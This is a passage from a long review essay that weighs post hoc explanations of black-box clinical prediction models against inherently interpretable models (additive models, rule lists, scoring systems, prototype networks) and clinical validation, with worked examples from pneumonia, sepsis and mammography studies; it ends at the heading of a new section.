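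Many medical models still come with no explanation. Only 47 of the 127 studies in the oral cancer review described an explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026), only 40 of 213 studies described one.

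## The case for explaining black-box models to clinicians and patients

People who want hospitals to explain black-box models usually assume that hospitals will use such models anyway. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 66% of physicians reported using some form of machine learning in late 2024. Many models in clinical use are hard for clinicians to interpret. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), who defend such explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, still advise developers to use a simple interpretable model whenever possible. But if a hospital has chosen a black box, they think the people who act on its predictions need some account of the reasons behind them.

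Supporters of this view give four main arguments. Each has its own premises, and they call for different kinds of explanation.

### Facts the model lacks

Clinicians nearly always know something about a patient that isn't in the model's inputs. To combine that knowledge with a prediction, they need to know what the prediction already takes into account.

Suppose the man with a 38% predicted risk of sepsis has a red, hot surgical wound, and that this finding triples the odds of sepsis. A 38% risk means odds of 0.38/0.62 = 0.61. If the model had no information about the wound, the doctor should triple the odds to 1.84, a risk of 65%. If the model had already used a nurse's record of the wound, the risk would still be 38%. A doctor who doesn't know whether the model used the wound may count it twice or not at all.

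A list of the model's inputs would help a lot here, and the supplier could print one in the manual. To weigh other facts, the doctor needs an explanation of the individual prediction. Suppose the man took steroid tablets at home and nobody recorded it. Steroids can raise the white cell count without infection. The doctor therefore has a reason to discount the alarm if the white cell count accounts for most of the predicted risk, but the steroids matter much less if a falling platelet count does. A feature attribution could show which count was responsible.

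Cinà and colleagues compare using a model's explanation to what doctors already do when tests conflict, such as when a CT scan seems to show an infected mass but the patient's blood has no signs of infection. With an explanation, doctors could weigh a model's prediction in a similar way, and might reject it because the model treated a worrying blood result as harmless.

Critics reply that clinicians often can't judge whether the explanation of a single prediction makes sense. Cinà and colleagues answer that this is mainly a problem with heat maps, which are ambiguous, whereas "glucose" in a patient's record has a clear meaning. The distinction is fair, but it means the case for explanations is weakest for scans, which account for much of medical AI.

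### Responsibility for the decision

Doctors have to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, and sometimes in court. A doctor who can only report that the software gave a figure of 38% seems to have little justification to offer. In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, which argues both sides of the question for intensive care, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) ask how doctors can take responsibility for decisions based on models they don't fully understand. They warn that doctors in this position may be unable to decide.

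A doctor could justify relying on an unexplained prediction by saying that the model has performed well on thousands of similar patients, which is roughly how doctors justify relying on a laboratory test. The premise that a prediction alone gives no grounds is therefore weak.

Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, defend the link between explanation and responsibility with a thought experiment. A well-validated model misclassifies COVID-19 as a common cold, and a doctor sends home a patient who needed a hospital bed and help with breathing. In one version the doctor does not know how the model reached its answer, while in the other the doctor fully understands the faulty process behind it and follows it anyway. The second doctor seems more to blame, so Yoon and colleagues conclude that interpretability is relevant to accountability.

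This is right, but a doctor who wanted to avoid blame might conclude that it is safer not to know. The argument needs the further premise that patients are better off if someone at the bedside can notice the flaw and has to answer for ignoring it. The thought experiment also assumes full understanding, and a chart of five LIME weights provides far less. A doctor given such a chart might take on the second doctor's share of the blame with little more insight than the first doctor had.

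Doctors already act to protect themselves against negligence claims. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), an interview study, notes that extra tests and referrals to specialists can offer some protection. An AI alarm that a doctor can neither explain nor safely ignore could be another reason to order a test or refer the patient.

### Reasons for patients

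Patients normally agree to a treatment after hearing why their doctor recommends it. If the recommendation depends on a model's prediction that the doctor can't explain, the patient has less to agree with or object to. Abgrall and colleagues fear a new kind of paternalism, in which patients and doctors defer to computers because they assume computers know best. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) offers a practical test of whether the patient can understand the proposal, influence it and see how to revisit the decision later. An explanation can fail this test by being so fluent that it ends the discussion too early.

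Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, agree that patients may reasonably ask for reasons, but argue that current methods rarely provide the ones patients want. They draw on the philosopher John Passmore's idea that an explanation has to resolve a particular puzzlement. Someone who asks why Jones died learns nothing from the reply that all men are mortal. Similarly, a feature attribution does not answer questions a patient might ask after an AI-assisted diagnosis, such as what alternatives the doctor considered, whether the doctor followed the AI's advice, how good the AI is, whether it is racially biased, or who developed it.

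Ploug and Holm describe three kinds of puzzlement. A patient facing a major decision may wonder how certain the diagnosis is, and needs to know how accurate the AI's advice is and why the doctor relied on it. A patient surprised that a neighbour with the same symptoms got a different diagnosis needs to hear why the neighbour's disease doesn't fit. A patient who suspects something has gone wrong may need a way to contest the result, such as a second opinion, more than an explanation. Even patients who want the model's reasons get a version simplified twice, first by the explanation method and then by the doctor.

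Part of this objection is mistaken, because LIME and SHAP both explain single predictions. Ploug and Holm, who use LIME as one of their main examples, write that current methods describe only how a system classifies patients in general. A counterfactual explanation also goes some way towards telling the surprised patient why she did not get a different result. The rest of the objection stands, because even an accurate SHAP chart would not tell a patient who built the model or how well it works for people like her. Ploug and Holm accept that explanations of the model can often be part of the answer, so a hospital that took consent seriously would have to offer them along with test results, the doctor's own reasoning and a way to get a second opinion.

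*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) similarly concludes that patients need a plain account of what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options. A specialist examining the bowel with a camera may instead want to know where the lesion is and which features point to a different diagnosis.

Patients may also care more about accuracy than explanation. Abgrall and colleagues cite a study in which members of the public put accuracy ahead of explainability in medical scenarios such as diagnosing a stroke, but valued explainability more in criminal justice. This is some evidence against making patients' wishes the main reason for explanation, but it doesn't show that patients would turn down explanations that didn't reduce accuracy.

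### Finding errors

A model can do well on test data by relying on a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues describe a well-known example from Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a model distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. An explanation exposed this fault, which would not have shown up in tests on photographs with the same pattern.

Abgrall and colleagues give two medical examples. One model predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of unscreened variables, and a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The visit was probably informative, since people tend to call a priest when a patient is dying. But if the hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits, the predictions could go wrong even though the patients were no different. In the other example, researchers used saliency maps and image-generating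 networks to study models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and found that some relied on the patient's position or on the letter "R" that marks the right side of the image.

These cases are good evidence that explanations help developers and auditors, but weaker evidence for showing them to clinicians, because researchers found the faults by studying the models at length rather than while treating a patient. Cinà and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee every way a model will fail, so clinicians who check the reasons for individual predictions can help detect wider problems. This is plausible for patient records, where an absurd input is easy to recognise, but clinicians would need time to check the explanations and someone to report problems to.

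Auditors can also find serious errors without seeing inside a model. Yoon and colleagues describe a secret insurance algorithm, applied to millions of Americans every year, that was biased against Black patients. Researchers discovered the bias by analysing large, detailed datasets, without access to the algorithm's reasoning. Yoon and colleagues say that such access would have made the discovery much easier, and they are probably right.

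Cinà and colleagues also argue that developers should use explanations to reject implausible models before clinical trials, which are slow and expensive and often fail. The first version of their paper, *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022), claimed that developers already discard the "vast majority" of models in this way. The 2025 version claims only that they may discard some, which is easier to defend.

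### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included a hypothetical, unexpected warning. For intensive care clinicians, the warning was an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient who had not seemed at risk. For emergency clinicians, it was a high risk score for a patient who looked generally well.

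The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which variables had driven the prediction so they could compare it with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed. They also asked how certain the model was, which changes in the patient's condition had influenced it and what information it lacked. They could accept a model's mistakes if the reasons were clear. Some liked the idea of seeing similar past patients when making a diagnosis, but not when time was short. All ten indicated that their continued trust would depend on whether the model's predictions matched what they saw in their own patients, which no explanation can guarantee.

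Ten volunteers from one hospital, most of whom already knew a fair amount about machine learning, can't represent clinicians in general. The interviewers also asked directly whether it would be helpful to see the measurements that had most influenced the model, and few people would refuse extra information that takes no effort to get. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how clinicians would use explanations than of how much they need them.

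Brown and colleagues asked 39 nurses and physicians in the United States to compare three types of explanation. Their model predicted whether a patient on an ordinary ward would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five artificial patients, the participants ranked the five measurements they thought most indicated danger. They then saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and an if-then rule in random order, and could change their ranking after each one. Feature attributions had the largest positive effects on trust, understanding and the rankings. Nearly half preferred to see several types together.

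The attributions may have done best partly because they contained more information, with an average of 5.6 measurements per patient compared with 3.8 for each of the other types. All five patients were at high risk, and the participants knew the model had flagged them. The study therefore couldn't show whether an explanation would have made anyone trust a false alarm less.

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, studied 16 staff who care for people with HIV in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. Participants used a mock-up that showed LIME explanations alongside three patients' predicted risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer controls the virus. Wu and colleagues report that participants wanted more explanation when the prediction differed from their own. They quote only one participant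 on this point, who would look at the explanation if they disagreed with a high-risk rating, but probably not if they agreed. A hospital could accommodate this by keeping explanations one click away.

Other participants wanted explanations to help them decide what to do. One said that if homelessness accounted for 15% of a patient's risk, a social worker might be able to find them housing. That may well be a good idea, but, as with the oxygen setting in Prescience, the weight doesn't show how much housing would help, even though these explanations appear to provide that information.

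The participants also wanted the model to consider housing, insurance and family support, because they used these facts when judging risk themselves. This fits the argument about facts the model lacks, although they wanted a better model as well as a better explanation.

In the Netherlands, *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians mostly wanted guidance on how to use and act on AI outputs in their normal work, while the experts concentrated on technical details and performance figures. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions, yet reported little support when a system was wrong or uncertain. A clear hospital policy may help a doctor in that position more than a feature attribution would.

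The need for explanation also varies with the task and the user's experience. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse thought advice to move a patient to another bed needed less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which doctors can confuse with chronic lung disease. Another thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff. A senior doctor said a plausible explanation would prompt them to reconsider their own view. That is useful if the model is right, but a plausible explanation for a wrong prediction might have the same effect.

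### Replies to the critics

Cinà and colleagues discuss seven criticisms of explainable AI and concede much of what the critics say. They accept that explanations can be wrong, that people tend to believe the ones that confirm their views, and that there is no objective measure of a good explanation. They see these problems as reasons to improve the methods and train the users. They point out that many researchers misuse p-values, but that this is not a good argument for abandoning significance tests. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because researchers still misuse p-values despite their training in statistics.

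Critics also point out that doctors prescribe drugs such as paracetamol without fully understanding how they work. Cinà and colleagues reply that medicine treats complex machines differently. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the operator has to know how they can fail. This comparison is a good argument for training people who use AI, but it supports manuals and global explanations more than local ones, because a radiographer needs to understand the machine in general and gets no explanation of how it produced each picture.

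Cinà and colleagues argue that hospitals can ask for both explanations and clinical trials, and they reject as a false choice the critics' view that hospitals should rely on trials instead. They think the need for explanation depends on what the software does. Software that speeds up the reconstruction of scans may not need any, while a tool that predicts complications might, if its users are expected to evaluate the reasons for its predictions.

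Abgrall and colleagues give an example that challenges supporters of explanation. The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial product, forecasts low blood pressure during surgery from the shape of the arterial pressure wave. Its developers selected its variables from millions of candidates, and its output has no simple physiological explanation. A list of the most important variables would probably mean little to an anaesthetist. After arguing both sides, they conclude that explainability is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for clinicians to accept AI. They recommend giving clinicians a fact sheet for each model, listing its purpose, main variables, data sources and known limitations.

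Cinà and colleagues' conclusion is more modest than their title suggests. They find no decisive argument for abandoning the search for better explanation methods, which is a much weaker claim than saying that clinicians should see today's explanations. In 2022 they suggested that guidelines should permit explanation methods without prescribing one, and require developers to justify the method they choose.

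Their broadest argument is that clinicians who can't question the software could lose control over care, becoming "mere executors" of interventions that someone else has proved effective, and that care could become dehumanising. Better trial results would not answer this worry, because it concerns the clinician's role rather than how many patients recover. But a post hoc explanation preserves that role only if it describes the model accurately enough for clinicians to challenge it. An interpretable model would let them question the calculation itself.

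## The case for replacing black boxes with interpretable models

The best-known medical example in favour of interpretable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe what went wrong and test a newer kind of model on data from the same project.

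### Asthma and pneumonia

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model whose output is a probability. The researchers also tried a program that learned if-then rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But doctors who used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

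The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma input, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression, where anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

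Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that people could correct in this way without losing accuracy. They used a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per input, and included some terms for pairs of inputs:

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = β₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*).

The left side is the log-odds of death, where *p* is the predicted probability. β₀ is a baseline, each *fⱼ* is a curve for one input, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a surface for two inputs, which a clinician can view as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no surfaces. Curves can fit medical data much better than straight lines. In the pneumonia model, the risk from age is flat between 18 and 50, rises slowly until 66 and then climbs steeply until about 90.

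The data covered 14,199 patients, each described by 46 inputs, and 10.9% of the patients died. Caruana and colleagues trained each model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The algorithm first fitted the single-input curves and then looked for pairs of inputs that explained the remaining errors. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which gave the model 56 terms.

| Model | AUC |
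|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (a sum of many small trees) | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 |

The differences are small, but the additive models did at least as well as the black boxes. The original neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the model with pairs also came close to those networks.

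The model also associated asthma with a lower risk of death, but it did so in a single term that an expert could delete. Suppose an asthmatic patient's log-odds of death are −2.2, a risk of 10%, and the asthma term contributes −0.7. Deleting the term raises the log-odds to −1.5 and the risk to 18%. An expert who thought asthma was dangerous could instead change the term to +0.7, giving log-odds of −0.8 and a risk of 31%. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change their average log-odds.

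The edited model would probably do slightly worse on the test data, because the asthmatics in those data did die less often. A hospital that chose between the two versions by AUC alone might therefore choose the dangerous one. This risk is a strong reason to have someone with medical knowledge read the model before anyone uses it.

Reading the model exposed other problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. These effects had gone unnoticed in the original project. The curve for heart rate looked odd because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the hospitals had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

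Someone who suspected the asthma problem could also have found it in a neural network by switching asthma on and off in the patients' records and comparing the predictions. With the additive model, experts can check every term without first suspecting a problem, and they know exactly how an edit will change the predictions. They still have to judge which surprising terms are mistakes. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations, not causes, and may change if someone adds or removes an input and retrains the model. If analysts removed asthma and retrained, the term for a related input such as wheezing might capture part of the same correlation.

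The same method becomes harder to follow as the number of inputs grows. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs and over 4,000 terms. The AUC was 0.783, almost the same as for boosted trees, but no expert could examine thousands of curves. The researchers instead listed the terms that added most to each patient's risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top terms included 40 hospital admissions, 19 of them in the past year. A doctor would read this list much like a SHAP chart, but it shows the values the model added together to calculate the risk.

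### Rudin's five objections

Rudin makes five objections to explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions. First, she calls it a myth that black boxes are needed for accuracy, at least for tables of data with meaningful inputs. She also argues that an interpretable model can improve accuracy by helping analysts improve the data. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models let her team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more.

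Her next objection is that explanations are not faithful to what the black box computes. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so it could have helped the linear model predict the scores even if COMPAS did not use race.

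Rudin's third objection is that even a correct explanation may leave out too much. She shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heat maps, one of the evidence for "husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look nearly identical. The maps show which parts of the image influenced the network, but not why it chose the dog over the flute. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't notice the problem. One photograph cannot show how common the problem is, and methods such as Grad-CAM can produce clearly different maps for different labels. A radiologist could still ask to compare the map for the network's diagnosis with the map for one it rejected.

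The fourth objection is that post hoc explanations help clinicians combine a prediction with facts the model lacks. Rudin thinks an interpretable model does this better. Suppose the sepsis model were additive and the white cell count added 0.9 to the log-odds for the man with a 38% risk. A doctor who knew that the man's steroid tablets fully accounted for his high count could subtract 0.9, which would reduce his risk to 20%. Subtracting the count's Shapley value from a black box's prediction would be less reliable, because that value also includes a share of the count's interactions with other inputs.

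Finally, Rudin argues that complicated systems make human error more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, some of which people type in by hand. If they make a mistake in 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. With five entries it would be 5%. This is a good argument for models with few inputs, whether or not they are interpretable. The additive pneumonia model is interpretable but has 46 inputs, so the same error rate would give a 37% chance of at least one mistake. Adding an explanation to a black box creates a separate problem, because analysts looking for faults have to check two models.

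### Must explanations be wrong?

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would be an equivalent model that people could understand, and the hospital could use it instead. An imperfect explanation must be wrong for some patients. If it agrees with the black box for 90% of patients, she argues, a doctor can't trust it, and therefore can't trust the black box either.

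This argument works fairly well against a surrogate presented as a description of the whole model. But a hospital can run both the surrogate and the black box and withhold the explanation whenever their predictions differ. The remaining explanations could still be unfaithful, as in the COMPAS example, but that is a separate problem from imperfect agreement. A poor explanation also does not make the black box untrustworthy, since a hospital might trust the model for its results in earlier patients.

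The argument is weaker against explanations that make a more limited claim. A counterfactual such as "The alarm would have stayed silent if the pulse had been 92" is incomplete, but anyone who can run the model can check it. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a different reason, which is that they can be useless even when true. She argues that the smallest change in the data may not be the easiest one for the person to make, and that nobody knows in advance which change would be easiest.

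Rudin also suggests calling most explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". These terms would be more accurate, and they fit her evidence better than the claim that explanations must be wrong. Clinicians need to know what such summaries leave out.

### Rule lists

Interpretable models often look like something a doctor could have written by hand, but it is hard to find one that is both short and accurate.

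A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the user reads from the top until one applies. A list for sepsis might raise the alarm if the pulse is above 110 and the blood pressure is low. Otherwise, it might raise the alarm if the temperature is above 38.5°C and the patient is confused. If neither rule applies, there is no alarm. Older algorithms build such models by adding whichever condition helps most at each step. Rudin says they may end up with 200 conditions when five would have been equally accurate.

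CORELS (certifiably optimal rule lists) looks for the best complete list. It finds the list *f* that minimises

(1/*n*) Σ 1[*f* is wrong about patient *i*] + λ × size(*f*).

The first part is the share of the *n* training patients whom the list misclassifies. The size is the number of rules, and λ is the extra error the designer would accept to remove one rule. With λ = 0.01, a list of three rules that misclassifies 15% of patients scores 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. A list of ten rules that misclassifies 12% scores 0.22, so the algorithm selects the shorter list.

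Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them. For example, suppose the best list so far scores 0.18, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify 17% of patients. Later rules apply only to the remaining patients, so they can't undo those mistakes. Every list that starts with these two rules must score at least 0.19, so the algorithm can discard them all at once.

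Rudin reports that CORELS took under a minute to find the best list of rules for a dataset of defendants in Florida. The list had three rules, used only age, sex and past offences, and was about as accurate as COMPAS. Because the algorithm proves that no other list scores better, a designer disappointed with the result should try different inputs or a different type of model rather than a longer search. Cinà and colleagues cite a medical example, an interpretable model for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate algorithms.

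Falling rule lists put the rules for the highest-risk patients first, so clinicians can identify these patients by checking only a few conditions. Classifying low-risk patients requires checking more. This order suits emergency care, where clinicians have little time to read when a decision is urgent.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives points for a few facts about a patient and converts the total into a risk. Doctors have designed hundreds of them. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give the example of the ATRIA score, which predicts strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A made-up score for sepsis might give one point for a pulse above 110, two for low blood pressure and one for confusion:

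| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A doctor can add up the points without a computer and see immediately that the score ignores, for example, a recent operation.

An algorithm called RiskSLIM chooses the points by minimising

(1/*n*) Σ log[1 + exp(−*yᵢ* Σ *bⱼxᵢⱼ*)] + λ × (number of non-zero *bⱼ*),

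where every *bⱼ* must be a whole number from −10 to 10. Here *xᵢⱼ* is fact *j* about patient *i*, *bⱼ* is the number of points for that fact, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the patient developed the condition and −1 otherwise. The logarithm is large when the model is confidently wrong. The second part charges λ for each fact that the score uses, which keeps it short.

Restricting the weights to whole numbers makes the problem much harder. Fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding its weights can discard useful information. If three symptoms each have a weight of 0.4, rounding turns all three into zero, although a patient with all of them has 3.3 times the odds of a patient with none. RiskSLIM searches the whole-number scores directly and can find the best one, or nearly the best, within minutes if the number of inputs is moderate. Rudin describes a collaborator who was working on a World Health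 Organization questionnaire to screen adults for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. He had spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand before RiskSLIM helped him.

### Prototype networks

Short rules and scores can't work directly on a scan, because no single pixel has a medical meaning. Rudin proposes a neural network that classifies images by comparing their parts, as experts often do when they explain a diagnosis to each other. During training, this network selects parts of the training images that are typical of each class, called prototypes. In Rudin's example, which uses photographs of birds, these include the head and throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. When the network receives a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of it resemble each prototype and multiplies each similarity by a weight. It then adds up the results for each class and chooses the class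 with the highest total.

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) examines a network that Barnett and colleagues designed to judge whether masses on mammograms are malignant. Radiologists marked the edges of the masses on some of the training images, and the training penalised the network for using irrelevant parts of the picture. For a new mammogram, the doctor sees which region the network used and which earlier masses, called prototypes, that region resembles. If the edge of a mass has a similarity of 0.9 to a spiky prototype with a weight of 3, and 0.2 to a smooth prototype with a weight of −2, the malignancy score is 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3.

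The doctor can follow this addition, but not how the network arrived at the 0.9. Many layers of an ordinary neural network produced that number, and they may have responded to the brightness of the edge as well as its shape. Rudin says the prototypes and similarities are the model's actual computations. This is true of the last step, which gives the model an advantage over a heat map made afterwards, but the earlier steps are still a black box.

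Grote distinguishes strong interpretability, as in a small decision tree, from moderate interpretability, where designers combine a neural network with parts that people can follow. He also questions how sharp the line is between an explanation built into a network's last layers and one added on top. One difference is that a prototype network bases its prediction on the input's similarities to the prototypes, so changing those similarities would change the diagnosis, whereas changing a post hoc heat map would not.

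### Why an accurate interpretable model might exist

The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin uses it to argue that a good interpretable model probably exists for many problems. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the Rashomon set as

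*R* = {*f* in *F* such that *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε},

where *F* is a family of models, *L* is the error on the training data, *f*\* is the best model and ε is the extra error that the analyst will tolerate. If the best model misclassifies 15% of patients and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the family that misclassifies 16% or fewer.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why noisy outcomes should make this set large. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, and no model that uses only the records can predict both correctly. A complex model can fit this noise in the training data, but that won't improve its predictions for new patients. Analysts therefore have to use simpler model families, in which a larger share of models perform about equally well.

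A complicated model often has a simpler one close to it that gives nearly the same predictions. For example, a curve with many small bends may lie close to a smooth curve. If the simple family can approximate the complicated one well, and the Rashomon set is large enough to include the models close to a good complicated model, then the set will include some simple models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) mentions proofs that noise produces many good models in specific cases, and a correlation between having many good models and having simple, accurate ones. The theory gives analysts a good reason to look for an interpretable model, but doesn't guarantee that they will find one.

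Rudin's claims have become more precise over time. In 2019 she and Carlson wrote that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model, even for deep neural networks. In 2025 she limited the argument against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability to problems with noisy outcomes. She said that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language, where the right answer is not random (a photograph of a chair always contains a chair). She also thinks that Breiman saw a trade-off because his simple models were too simple. He used linear models and decision trees built one split at a time, whereas hers include additive models and trees that modern computers have optimised as a whole.

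Medicine includes both noisy problems, such as predicting whether a patient will die within a month, and problems with little noise, such as detecting a metal screw on an X-ray. Many scans are somewhere in between, because a cancer and a scar can cast shadows that look the same. The Rashomon argument is therefore strongest for predictions from patients' records.

Having many good models also creates a problem, because models with indistinguishable test results may process the data in substantially different ways (D'Amour, 2021, *Revisiting Rashomon*). Two models that are equally accurate at one hospital could therefore perform differently at another. If an analyst picks one interpretable model from thousands, its rules show how that model predicts, not how the disease works. Rudin considers the choice an advantage, because experts can select a model that makes medical sense. The pneumonia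 study supports her, since experts could reject a model that treated asthma as protective even if it was slightly more accurate on the old data.

### Two proposed mandates

Rudin thinks that good interpretable models are rare partly because companies can profit more from secret ones. A hospital might pay for every prediction from a secret model, but not for a scoring sheet that it could print for free. Interpretable models can also require more computing and more time from experts. She thinks this extra effort is justified in high-stakes decisions, where the harm from a flawed model would outweigh it.

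She proposes two rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

The stricter rule would need a definition of equal performance. A difference of 0.003 in AUC might be due to chance in a small study but matter to many patients in a national programme. It is also unclear who would have to search for the interpretable alternative, or how hard they would have to look. Rudin wants companies to do this, but they would have little reason to do it well. She acknowledges that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from developing useful products, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for models they make public.

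The weaker rule seems more practical. A company could still make a poor attempt at an interpretable model, but if it had to publish the result, a university team with access to the data could show that a better one existed. Hospitals could then decide whether the black box's extra accuracy justified using it.

### Do people understand interpretable models?

A model that people can follow in principle may not help them in practice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its prediction. The model used either two or eight inputs. Everyone received the same prediction for nearly all the apartments, so any differences in their answers came from how the researchers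 presented the model.

People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box, although they would have done better on average by simply following the model.

The results for mistakes were more worrying. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this figure corrected the price less than people who could not, probably because the formula gave them too much to read and distracted them from the odd layout. When the researchers added a message pointing out unusual apartments, the difference essentially disappeared. People also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing the model.

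Clinicians might do better because they know more about patients than most people know about apartments, but they also have less time. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, but the pneumonia model has 56 terms. The experiments are a good reason to test interpretable models with clinicians and to try simple changes, such as flagging unusual patients or asking doctors for their own estimates first.

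They are weaker evidence against checking a model before anyone uses it. An expert who spends a week reading a pneumonia model's curves can find the asthma problem. Correcting it at that stage protects every later patient, whether or not the doctors on the ward look at the curves.

Another argument for interpretable models is that doctors may ignore predictions they don't understand, so a less accurate but interpretable model could help more patients. Suppose doctors would misjudge 100 patients without help. A black box judges 80 of them correctly, but doctors follow it only half the time, so 40 patients benefit. An interpretable model judges 70 correctly, and if doctors follow it 70% of the time, 49 benefit. This conclusion depends on how often doctors follow each model, and the apartment experiments found no such difference among members of the public. Doctors might also come to trust a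 black box after seeing good results.

Grote conditionally defends interpretable models. He doubts that decision trees or regression models can replace neural networks for reading scans, but finds the more moderate approach of building medical knowledge into models more promising. He expects such models to perform more steadily when used in a new hospital, because they are less likely to rely on accidental features of the training images. He would prefer a less accurate interpretable model that works predictably across hospitals to a model that performs very well under some conditions but "can go horribly wrong" in others.

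That preference assumes that interpretable models are more stable, which experiments would need to test. The mammography system had an AUC about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91, and Grote says it is unclear how an unrestricted network would have compared. No one had shown that doctors made fewer wrong diagnoses when they used the system.

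## The case for clinical validation over explanation

In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023; not the Holm who co-writes with Ploug) calls the case for judging medical AI by clinical evidence the "Validation View". On this view, clinicians may use a black box's output if the system has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and devices. The doctor on call would not need to know why the sepsis model gave the 67-year-old man a 38% risk, as long as good studies had shown that its predictions were accurate and that patients did better when doctors acted on them.

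Researchers need different studies to establish those two findings. In internal validation, developers test a model on patients they set aside from the hospitals that supplied the training data. External validation uses patients from places or periods the training data did not cover. Both measure accuracy, but an accurate model can still make no difference to patients' health. A randomised trial can detect a difference because it assigns patients by chance to care with or without the model and compares their outcomes.

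### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

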